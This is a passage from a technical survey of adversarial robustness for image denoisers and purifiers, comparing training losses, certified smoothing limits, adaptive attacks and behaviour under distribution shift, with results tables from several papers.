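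A different kind of noise would not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of pixel values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit for every smoothing method that relies only on the probability of a correct answer under noise. Methods that use more information about the classifier could do better, but the one that paper discusses is 100 times slower.

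Harmless-looking changes can also fall outside the radius. Raising every pixel value in an ImageNet photograph by one level moves it an L2 distance of 1.5, and shifting it sideways by one pixel usually moves it much further.

### Why a certificate is not evidence of a learned manifold

The theorem applies to any function, including a program that always answers "truck" and so has an infinite certified radius. A certificate therefore cannot show how the base classifier reaches its answers. A high $p_A$ for the correct class, however, shows that the denoiser and classifier together can recover the class from an image covered in Gaussian noise. This requires some knowledge of what images look like, but not necessarily a model of the data manifold.

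The certified radius is also the same in all directions, because its formula depends only on the length of the perturbation, whereas the manifold argument implies that protection should vary with direction. The guarantee therefore covers the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues studied as well as off-manifold ones.

Experiments also show that high certified accuracy does not require faithful restoration. A classifier trained on noisy images, with no reconstruction stage, was certified on more ImageNet images than Salman and colleagues' denoisers allowed. Their MSE denoiser restored a very noisy photograph of an elephant more naturally than their denoiser fine-tuned with the stability loss, which left strange artefacts. The fine-tuned denoiser still gave better certified accuracy.

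## Experiments on training loss and robustness

Most denoisers used as defences learn by minimising MSE, but in several experiments the denoiser with the lowest reconstruction error did not protect the classifier best. This is partly because "reconstruction error" can refer to three different quantities. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) states a general form of the assumption these experiments contradict, that a purified image with a lower loss on a task that needs no labels should also be easier to classify correctly.

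### Three kinds of error

For a denoiser $r$, images with $n$ pixel values, random noise $z$ and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the three errors are

$$E_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x)-x\|^2$$

$$E_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x+z)-x\|^2$$

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\|r(x+\delta)-x\|^2$$

Training a plain autoencoder lowers the clean error, and training a denoising autoencoder lowers the noise error. Neither lowers the worst-case error directly, because that would require searching for the most harmful $\delta$ during training.

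The error on noisy images is an average over all directions, so it can be low even if the denoiser amplifies changes in one direction. Suppose that, near some CIFAR-10 image, a denoiser removes noise completely in 3,071 of the 3,072 directions but multiplies any change in the last one by 10. Noise with variance $s^2$ per value then leaves an MSE of $100s^2/3072$, or about $0.03s^2$, so the denoiser seems to remove 97% of the noise. But if an attacker finds the last direction and puts the whole perturbation along it, the denoiser makes that perturbation ten times larger.

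If the denoiser is nearly linear around the image, its error on random noise limits the worst-case error only loosely, because the largest amplification can be $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical one, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10. If the denoiser is not linear, this limit does not hold, because random noise almost never goes as far in any one direction as an attack does.

Robustness also depends on how the classifier responds to the error the denoiser leaves. Suppose a denoiser leaves an error of ±0.01 on each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, which gives an MSE of 0.0001. A linear classifier with weights of ±1 adds or subtracts each pixel. The error shifts the classifier's score by $784 \times 0.01 = 7.84$ if its signs match those of the weights, but typically by about $\sqrt{784} \times 0.01 = 0.28$ if its signs are random.

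If a linear classifier with weights of ±1 scores a 784-pixel image, an error of 0.01 per pixel left after denoising shifts the score by 7.84 when its signs match those of the weights, but typically by only 0.28 when its signs are random. The MSE is the same in both cases. To reduce the shift from the matching error to 0.28, the denoiser would have to lower its MSE by a factor of 784. An error of 0.1 per pixel with random signs has an MSE 100 times higher than the matching error, but typically shifts the score by only 2.8. A denoiser can therefore increase the pixel error and still make the classifier's answer more reliable.

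### How a small residue grows

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, observed this mismatch on ImageNet. They trained two denoisers to minimise the absolute difference from the clean image, a pixel loss closely related to MSE. One was a convolutional autoencoder with a narrow middle. The other was a U-net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow middle. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. Unlike denoisers trained only on clean images, both learned from 210,000 attacked images, which the team made from 30,000 photographs.

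The table gives the pixel error and the classifier's accuracy in percent. The oblivious attacks targeted the defended classifier, while the transferred attacks used a classifier that was not involved in training. Attack budgets are L-infinity limits, measured in brightness levels.

| Test images | Error, no denoiser | Error, autoencoder | Error, U-net | Accuracy, no denoiser | Accuracy, autoencoder | Accuracy, U-net |
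|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 75.3 |
| Oblivious, 4 levels | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 14.5 | 51.4 | 20.0 |
| Oblivious, 16 levels | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| Transferred, 4 levels | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 61.2 | 55.9 | 67.5 |
| Transferred, 16 levels | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 55.7 |

Under the oblivious attack with a budget of 4 levels, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error but raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. With a budget of 16, the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, yet accuracy fell slightly. Pixel error therefore doesn't predict which denoiser will be more robust, although the U-net, which had the lower error, did better on clean images and against transferred attacks.

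To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining error through the classifier. If $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for the clean image and $x_p$ is the denoised image, the relative error at that layer is

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Liao and colleagues averaged the error at each layer of the classifier over 30 attacked images. The U-net greatly reduced the error in the pixels, but the remaining error grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was close to the error from the attack without any denoiser, and much larger than the error from Gaussian noise. They call this error amplification. It resembles the aligned residue in the linear example, except that here many layers contribute.

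### Comparing features instead of pixels

Their remedy was to change the loss and keep the same U-net. The new loss compares what the classifier computes from the denoised image $\hat{x}$ with what it computes from the clean one:

$$\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

They tried this with the features from the last convolutional layer and with the raw class scores. Another version used the correct label and the classifier's ordinary training loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

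| What the loss compares | Clean | Oblivious, 4 | Oblivious, 16 | Transferred, 4 | Transferred, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Features | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Raw class scores | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Predicted and correct label | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

Replacing the pixel loss with one based on class scores raised accuracy by 55 points under both oblivious attacks. The network and training images stayed the same, so the loss must account for the difference. The denoiser trained on class scores left larger pixel errors than the attack had caused. Liao and colleagues conclude that this denoiser removes some of the perturbation and adds changes that push the image towards the correct class.

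The denoiser also worked with a classifier and with classes it had not been trained on. Under the 16-level oblivious attack, one classifier reached 71.7% accuracy with a denoiser trained using another classifier's scores, compared with 72.9% with one trained using its own. In a separate test, a denoiser trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%. A system built on the feature version came first among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition.

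None of these attacks took the denoiser into account. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, with a perturbation budget of 4 levels. Accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the classifier output any wrong label they chose.

Later attacks did not even need access to the denoiser. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, report that perturbations of up to 16 levels, computed jointly on several other classifiers, fooled a system with the guided denoiser 82.6% of the time. The comparison of losses is still informative about ordinary oblivious attacks, but it doesn't show that a feature loss protects against an attacker who adapts. It also doesn't show how much a feature loss would help under clean-only training,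 because the denoisers were trained on attacked images.

### Measurements in other networks

Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, also compared MSE with accuracy. They trained two denoisers with MSE on attacked images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. All the attacks used gradients from one small classifier. The table gives one denoiser's results on validation images, with a larger classifier that scored 82.0% on clean images.

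| Attack | MSE before denoising | MSE after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, light | 0.166 | 0.268 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| One-step, heavy | 6.018 | 2.703 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Iterated, light | 1.071 | 0.689 | 59.4 | 66.8 |
| Iterated, heavy | 3.621 | 1.415 | 29.6 | 45.7 |
| Iterated with momentum | 1.262 | 0.574 | 76.4 | 78.4 |

Denoising usually lowered the MSE and raised accuracy, so the two are related, but the relation differs a lot between attacks. After denoising, images from the light iterated attack had an MSE of 0.689, and the classifier got 66.8% of them right. Images from the momentum attack had nearly twice that MSE before any denoising, yet the classifier got 76.4% of them right.

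The other denoiser, a U-net, had a higher MSE than the denoiser in the table (8.5 versus 7.4) on training images from the heavy one-step attack. Four of the five classifiers still did three to five points better with the U-net.

Yoon and colleagues also measured the distance between clean and attacked images at each layer. It stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the last, fully connected one, whereas Liao and colleagues found steady growth. Different scales may explain part of the disagreement. Liao and colleagues divided the distance by the size of the clean features. Yoon and colleagues divided it only by the number of features, so their distance is larger at layers that output larger numbers. Both groups found that a denoiser trained on pixels left much of the disturbance at the top of the network.

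Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, trained an autoencoder with a loss that used features from a network other than the defended classifier. The loss added MSE on the pixels to MSE on features from three layers of VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. The autoencoder was trained only on attacked images, and the attacker did not know about it. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 83.0% on MNIST and 38.5% on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. In the same tests, accuracy was 83.3% and 42.2% with Liao's denoiser, and 92.5% and 47.0% with an adversarially trained classifier.

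These results are weak evidence about the effect of the feature loss, because Sivamani reports no version trained on pixels alone. The accuracies without a defence are also identical for the two data sets, which suggests a copying error. VGG-16 is needed only during training, so an attacker can ignore it and compute gradients through the autoencoder and the classifier, although Sivamani hoped that the extra network would make the system harder to attack.

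Naseer and colleagues compared versions of a purifier trained with different losses. The training perturbations were chosen, without using labels, to change VGG features as much as possible. The full loss combined a feature term, a pixel term and a discriminator that compared purified images with clean ones. The transferred attack that had defeated Liao's denoiser succeeded 31.9% of the time against the full system. Removing the pixel term weakened the defence slightly, but without the feature term the network never learned to purify well.

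The same network was not effective against this attack when trained as a Gaussian denoiser, using only clean images with added noise. A version trained on one-step attacks did somewhat better. If the Gaussian version kept the feature loss, as the paper's description suggests, a feature loss alone cannot make up for the lack of adversarial perturbations in training.

### Training through the classifier

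Liao's denoiser trained on a fixed set of attacked images, so it never met perturbations designed to get past it. The autoencoder of Li and colleagues, which kept much of its accuracy on MNIST under adaptive attack, did. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(r(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\, D(r(x), x)\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss of the fixed classifier, $D$ is the reconstruction error on clean images and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. On MNIST, Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, so nothing in the loss required the output to look like the input. The system still classified 99.1% of clean digits correctly and 94.8% under PGD. A network can therefore be a good purifier without being trained to reconstruct anything.

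This robustness cost more on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in percent for attacks computed through the whole system.

| System | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.2 | 22.6 | 10.4 |
| Liao's denoiser, retrained | 83.3 | 18.1 | 9.7 |
| Autoencoder trained through the classifier | 63.5 | 50.8 | 43.6 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 71.1 | 52.1 | 48.2 |

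Liao's denoiser made the system slightly worse under both attacks. The autoencoder trained through the classifier quadrupled accuracy under PGD but lowered it by 26 points on clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier itself did better on all three measures. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reduced every system's accuracy to at most 0.2%, but that attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so the scores don't show how large the perturbations had to be.

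The autoencoder also loses some of the generality that makes clean-only training attractive. Li and colleagues tested the autoencoder trained with their main MNIST classifier on four others. With three convolutional classifiers, accuracy under PGD was between 88.2% and 90.9%. With a fully connected one, it fell to 71.8%, and accuracy on clean digits fell to 79.7%. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once, none of them the fully connected network, raised these two figures to 85.4% and 95.0%. The method still requires a chosen type of perturbation, labels and at least one classifier, none of which an ordinary denoising autoencoder needs.

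Similar training can also make a diffusion purifier more robust to an attacker who knows all its random draws. Hoang and colleagues list results from Liu's group, who fine-tuned diffusion models on perturbations aimed at the classifier. Under this attack, the accuracy of the DDIM version rose from 5.0% to 39.2%, with no loss of clean accuracy, but that of the DDPM version rose only from 16.8% to 17.1%.

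### Changing only the loss under clean-only training

The most useful experiment for clean-only training would change only the loss, keeping the network, clean images, noise and training length the same, and attack each resulting system adaptively. Such evidence is scarce. Lu's group compared MSE with absolute error in MagNet, but only using attacks not adapted to MagNet. Salman's group found that their stability loss usually gave better certified accuracy than MSE, but they trained the stability denoisers for longer.

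Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) tested a similar defence in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*. They trained a plain autoencoder on about 100 million photographs, then made a second version by adjusting only the decoder with gradients from an ImageNet classifier, so that it would keep the information the classifier uses. They used no adversarial examples to train either version. The plain version lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points, while the adjusted version did not lower it.

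When Folz and colleagues attacked each autoencoder and classifier together, the adjusted version was consistently more robust. But it did not stop one-step and iterated attacks computed on the classifier alone, which reduced accuracy about as much as with no defence. These are oblivious attacks, which require less knowledge than attacking the two together, although Folz and colleagues present them as simulating a hypothetical, more hostile attacker.

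As with Defense-GAN, attacks computed through the autoencoder were generally less successful than attacks computed on the bare classifier, even though the attacker knew more. Carlini and Wagner's attack was the exception. The weaker results suggest that gradients through the autoencoder were a poor guide to effective perturbations, so the adjusted version's advantage over the plain one may come from misleading the attack rather than from removing perturbations. A decoder that preserves everything the classifier responds to will also preserve perturbations aimed at that classifier.

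No study from 2025 or 2026 among the works discussed here isolates the loss under clean-only training. The closest is by Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, who compared six objectives on CIFAR-10, but with purifiers trained on attacked images and tested with oblivious attacks. They preferred absolute error to MSE, and the best objective kept 88.7% accuracy under attack. Two of the others, for a clean image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, were

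$$D(r(x'), x) + D(r(x), x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(r(x), x) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, D(r(x), r(x'))$$

If the purifier reproduces clean images perfectly, the two objectives differ only in the weight $1/\lambda$. Both gave 94.7% accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under attack was 82.7% with the objective on the left and 0.85% with the one on the right. The weight or the course of training must have made the difference, so it is risky to credit a loss formula with a result when other settings might also matter.

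**Structural and perceptual losses.** Losses designed to match human judgement have been tested even less as defences. *Learning to Generate Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2015) compares autoencoders trained on structural similarity (SSIM) with others trained on MSE or absolute error, but its subject is image generation. Recent work on purification mostly uses such measures to judge the output. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports an SSIM of 0.927 between purified and clean images, compared with 0.834 for DiffPure. A higher SSIM does not imply more robustness. When Lee and Kim guided a diffusion purifier with SSIM, that version preserved clean images best but was the easiest to attack.

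**Jacobian penalties.** A contractive autoencoder adds a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian $J_e$ to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|d(e(x)) - x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|J_e\|_F^2\right]$$

*Autoencoders* (2020) notes that the two terms conflict, because codes that barely change are difficult to decode. According to *Representation Learning* (2012), the penalty's advantages over noise are that $\lambda$ can be set separately and no random samples are needed, but it covers only infinitesimal changes to the input.

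The penalty also doesn't constrain the decoder. If the encoder halves every number in its code and the decoder doubles them again, the penalty falls to a quarter, but the reconstruction and any perturbation in it stay the same. Penalising the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder fixes this, but adds little to training with faint noise, which already includes such a penalty with $\lambda = s^2$. In the two-coordinate Gaussian example, $\lambda = 0.09$ gives the same map as training noise of 0.3. Both versions of the penalty also sum the response over all directions, so weak responses in most directions can mask a strong response in one.

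Most tests of Jacobian penalties against adversarial attacks have used classifiers. Gu and Rigazio applied a penalty to each layer of their classifiers. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds the penalty after ordinary training and reports high robustness to three attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither result shows how the penalty would affect a separate reconstruction model.

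For ordinary denoising, the choice of pixel loss seems to matter less than the choice of training noise. *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) compares denoisers trained with MSE and with absolute error, but includes no adversarial test. On synthetic noise, absolute error gave better results by 0.09 to 0.78 decibels (an MSE about 2 to 16% lower). Changing the noise in the training images had effects roughly ten times as large. On real noise, training with MSE gave better results by about 0.6 decibels.

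## Tests on unfamiliar noise and unfamiliar images

A denoiser may receive noise or images unlike its training data, which is called distribution shift. An adversarial perturbation is an extreme case. Researchers have tested denoisers on noise of a new strength or type, on noise chosen to defeat them, and on new kinds of image. Comparing the results helps to show whether a clean-trained denoiser that fails under attack does so because the input is unfamiliar or because the attacker has found an unusually harmful direction for the perturbation.

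### Noise outside the training range

In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues trained denoisers on 400 photographs with Gaussian noise, then tested them on stronger noise. They used four architectures, including a U-net and DnCNN, a standard denoiser with 20 convolutional layers. All four worked well on noise within the training range but much worse on noise beyond it. A DnCNN trained on noise of up to 10 brightness levels performed poorly at 90 levels.

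Mohan and colleagues linked the failure to the constants that each layer adds to its sums. These networks also replace negative values with zero. For any one input $y$, such a network acts as a linear map plus a constant:

$$r(y) = A_y\,y + b_y$$

Here $A_y$ is the Jacobian at $y$, and $b_y$ is the net bias, the combined effect of all the added constants. Within the training range, the net bias was small and the linear part did most of the denoising. Beyond that range, the net bias grew steeply and the network removed much less noise than the image contained.

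The remedy was to remove every added constant and retrain. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ then multiplies the output by the same number, so $r(\alpha y) = \alpha\,r(y)$. This ties strong noise to weak noise. If $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level, then

$$r(x + 90z) = 9\,r\!\left(\frac{x}{9} + 10z\right)$$

For this network, removing noise of 90 levels from a photograph is therefore the same task as removing noise of 10 levels from a copy with one ninth of the brightness and contrast. Training included noise of 10 levels, and ordinary photographs contain many dark, faint patches, which probably helps. The bias-free networks did as well as the originals within the training range and kept working at more than ten times the trained noise level. Mohan and colleagues say their observations do not fully explain this success. *Small, Bias-Free,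 Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) builds on the same scaling argument.

Bias-free networks trained on Gaussian noise also worked on uniform noise. In preliminary tests on images that were both blurred and noisy, however, they did no better than ordinary networks at unseen levels of blur. The scaling property covers changes in noise strength but not in blur.

Removing the bias terms from a network gives no particular protection against adversarial perturbations, whose direction matters more than their strength. The Jacobian of a bias-free network is the same at $\alpha y$ as at $y$, so a direction the network fails to suppress in one image also survives in a brighter copy.

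Mohan and colleagues found that this Jacobian is close to a projection. It leaves a small set of directions almost unchanged and nearly removes the rest. The preserved directions contain almost all of the clean image, and their number is roughly inversely proportional to the noise level. A perturbation in the preserved directions should therefore pass through almost intact, though Mohan and colleagues did not test one.

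### Noise chosen to defeat the denoiser

Yan (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, attacked the denoiser's output directly, with no classifier involved. Starting from a noisy image $y = x + z$, the attack looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|r(y+\delta) - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon, \quad \sum_i \delta_i = 0$$

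The second condition requires the perturbation to have a mean of zero. Without it, the attack could add the same value to every pixel, which changes the brightness but doesn't look like noise. After each gradient step, the attack subtracts the mean from $\delta$ and then shrinks $\delta$ if it exceeds the budget. Yan proves that these two operations give the nearest perturbation that meets both conditions.

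Yan reduced the random noise when adding the perturbation, so the total was never stronger than in the comparison with purely random noise. For instance, with a total of 15 levels and a perturbation of 7, the random part had a standard deviation of 8. The table gives the quality of the denoised image as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the MSE is ten times lower. The denoiser was a DnCNN trained on Gaussian noise of up to 25 levels. Set12 and Set68 are standard collections of greyscale test images.

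| Test images | Total noise | Gaussian | Uniform | Perturbation of 5 levels | Perturbation of 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set12 | 15 | 32.78 | 32.81 | 26.91 | 26.25 |
| Set12 | 25 | 30.39 | 30.41 | 24.32 | 22.96 |
| Set68 | 15 | 31.68 | 31.68 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
| Set68 | 25 | 29.16 | 29.15 | 24.26 | 23.12 |

Image quality barely changed when uniform noise replaced Gaussian noise, but it fell by 4.9 to 7.4 decibels when an adversarial perturbation replaced less than half of the Gaussian noise. An image with noise of 15 levels starts at 24.6 decibels, so on Set12 the denoiser removed about 85% of the squared error from Gaussian noise but at most about 31% under the stronger attack. The network therefore had a high worst-case error despite its low average error. The test included no classifier, so it does not show how often the remaining error would change a label.

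Yan's remedy, hybrid adversarial training, computes new attacks on the denoiser throughout training and minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\|r(y)-x\|_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\|r(y)-r(y+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term rewards good denoising of random noise, and the second rewards giving the same output with and without the perturbation. On Set68, with a total of 15 levels and a perturbation of 7, this objective raised quality from 26.08 to 27.34 decibels, recovering less than a quarter of the quality lost to the attack. Quality on Gaussian noise fell by 0.3 decibels.

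The improvement on real camera noise was much larger. PolyU, CC and SIDD are sets of photographs from cameras and smartphones, and BM3D is a classical denoising method that uses no neural network. The table again gives PSNR in decibels.

| Method | PolyU | CC | SIDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 37.40 | 35.19 | 25.65 |
| Network trained on Gaussian noise | 35.86 | 33.56 | 27.20 |
| Network trained only on attacked images | 36.77 | 34.49 | 27.08 |
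| Network with hybrid adversarial training | 37.82 | 36.26 | 33.44 |
| Network trained on real noisy photographs | – | – | 33.50 |

The network trained only on Gaussian noise did worse than BM3D on two of the three sets. With hybrid training, the network nearly matched one trained on real noisy photographs and their clean versions, although its training included no real noise. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* (2022), the paper version of this work, notes that such photographs are often unavailable in fields like medical radiology.

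Yan attributes the result to the attack's search around each training image, which prepares the denoiser for other kinds of noise nearby. This can't be the full explanation, because training only on attacked images included a similar search and brought no improvement on SIDD. The term that keeps the two outputs similar also seems to matter. The denoiser that handled unfamiliar noise best was not trained only on clean images.

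### Attacked images from another data set

In *Rethinking Self-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Adversarial Sample Recovery* (2024), Li, Angelov and Suri changed both the images and the attack between training and testing. They trained one variational autoencoder on 10,000 clean photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and a second on 40,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, without giving it the clean originals.

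To connect the two autoencoders, the researchers kept the first one fixed and passed the second encoder's code for each attacked image through it. The first decoder turned this code into an image, the first encoder turned that image back into a code, and the second decoder was trained to rebuild the attacked image from the new code. The training loss also penalised differences between the codes before and after this loop. The finished system joins the second encoder to the first decoder, so only its decoder was trained solely on clean images.

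The team tested the system on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They attacked these pictures with seven methods and measured the share of pixels the system recovered correctly. The table gives the averages in percent, including results for unattacked pictures. DRR and RR are earlier recovery methods the team retrained on the same data.

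| Method | Same attack in training and testing | Different attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster system | 72.3 | 70.8 |
| DRR | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| RR | 70.3 | 56.9 |

The Lancaster system lost only 1.5 points when the attack changed, while RR lost more than 13. Under the seven unseen attacks, the Lancaster system led DRR by only 0.1 points, and DRR did better against three of them. On unattacked images, the Lancaster system recovered 87.9% of pixels, so it changed a noticeable part of images that needed no repair.

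Li, Angelov and Suri measure recovered pixels, which are a poor substitute for robust accuracy, and they set no tolerance for counting a pixel as correct. One passage describes comparing the output with the input instead of the clean original, which would reward a network for copying the perturbation. They report no adaptive attack and no separate score for the clean autoencoder. Their results suggest that a system trained on some attacks can work against others, but provide little evidence about training without attacks.

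### Unfamiliar images that autoencoders reproduce well

Anomaly detection, the search for abnormal images, often relies on the same assumption as MagNet's detectors: that a clean-trained autoencoder reproduces unfamiliar images badly.

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) tested that assumption on several models, including a denoising autoencoder. Its measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a larger reconstruction error than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the autoencoder usually reproduces unfamiliar images better than familiar ones. The table gives results for models trained on CIFAR-10.

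| Model | Plain grey images | House numbers | Clothing | Faces | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 1.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.671 | 0.669 | 1.0 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 1.0 |

The denoising autoencoder was not trained on images of house numbers, but it reproduced them better than CIFAR-10 images in more than 80% of comparisons. Training with noise gave it almost no advantage over the plain autoencoder. Both detected random noise every time, which shows that an autoencoder that reliably detects noise can still fail to identify a picture as unfamiliar.

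The same happened with digits. A denoising autoencoder trained on every MNIST digit except 1 had an AUC of 0.124 for detecting a 1. It could apparently reconstruct a 1 from the strokes of the other digits. Yoon, Noh and Park suggest that a 4 and a 7 can likewise combine into something like a 9.

Their normalised autoencoder deals with this by searching during training for images that the network reproduces well and raising the error on those that don't resemble the training data. This increased the average AUC over the ten digits from 0.731 to 0.955. The method needs no adversarial examples for a classifier, but unlike ordinary clean-only training, it searches for the network's own failures, as Yan's training does.

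An autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs that are very far from its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for linear autoencoders, which keep an input's position along a few directions and discard the rest. If all the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the autoencoder learns to keep positions along the diagonal, so it reproduces (100, 100) without error. ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, can behave in the same way because, far enough out, moving further no longer switches any unit on or off, and the network acts as a linear map.

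Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. They searched the possible codes and decoded one far from those of the training digits. The result resembled none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, about 600 times lower than the lowest error on any normal digit, 8.47. Judged by reconstruction error, the unfamiliar shape therefore looked more normal than any real digit, despite the narrow code.

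The effect did not appear for every choice of digits or every set of starting weights, and sometimes it disappeared in one pass through the training data and returned in the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that a user who has only normal data can't tell whether a particular autoencoder will fail. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) says the causes of such failures are still not understood well enough.

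In these experiments, an autoencoder trained on normal images learned strokes, edges and smooth areas that it can combine into images unlike any in its training data, so it is not limited to reproducing normal images. This is partly useful for a purifier, because an unusual but genuine photograph should come out intact. But it also means that the network will not necessarily correct an image just because it is outside the training data. The evidence is indirect, since grey squares and invented digits far exceed any normal perturbation budget.

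### Diffusion purification of corrupted photographs

Diffusion purifiers add strong noise and rebuild much of the image, so they might bring unfamiliar photographs closer to the training data. Researchers have tested this on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression, each at five levels of severity.

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it at the highest severity. The paper compared DiffPure with its own method, DDA. The table gives accuracy in percent for five classifiers.

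| Classifier | Clean photographs | Corrupted, no purifier | Corrupted, DiffPure | Corrupted, DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 29.7 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 39.3 | 28.8 | 44.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 40.5 | 28.9 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9 | 45.6 | 32.7 | 49.4 |

DiffPure made every classifier perform worse, and the classifiers that were best at handling corruption declined the most. A purifier that gives some protection against attacks can therefore do harm when an image has been changed by accident.

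DDA uses the same diffusion model and raised accuracy for all five classifiers. At each reverse step it compares coarse versions of the input and the current estimate, and steers the estimate towards the input. It also averages the classifier's predictions for the original and purified images, which limits the damage when purification fails. The clean-trained model was therefore useful only with help from the input, which could be a weakness under attack. Lee and Kim found that guidance towards the input made GDMP easier to fool. DDA's guidance uses only coarse structure, which may carry less of a perturbation, but Gao and colleagues designed it for corruption, not attacks.

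*GDA* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier diffusion methods work mainly on noise-like corruption, and that a model trained only on the original data may be unable to undo other shifts. The method adds guidance from the classifier's uncertainty and from CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.5 to 7.4 points on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised photographs. These gains depend on information from outside the diffusion model, which was trained only on clean images.

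Chen and Lu pointed out in 2025 that classifiers usually train on rotated, recoloured and blended images, while diffusion models train without them so that their output looks natural. The purifier may then push an unfamiliar image towards the training data even when the classifier could have handled the original. This would help to explain why the strongest classifiers lost the most in Gao's test.

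*NAPPure* (2025) argues that standard purification is specific to additive perturbations, in which the attacker adds a pattern to the image. Blur, by contrast, makes a change that depends on the image itself. A denoiser trained to remove noise that is independent of the image was not trained on such changes, and Mohan's bias-free networks also had difficulty with them.

### One cause for errors in noise and errors under attack

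Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial errors and errors in random noise are two signs of the same problem. Every classifier has an error set, the region of image space that it misclassifies. An attack measures the distance from an image to the nearest point of this set, while a noise test measures the fraction of the image's noisy copies that fall inside it. Even when only 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, there is usually an error close to the original image, as the formula for linear classifiers showed.

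Part of this argument is a theorem that holds for any classifier, including one with a denoiser in front. Take many copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, and suppose the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of them wrong, with $\mu$ below one half. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is then at most

$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

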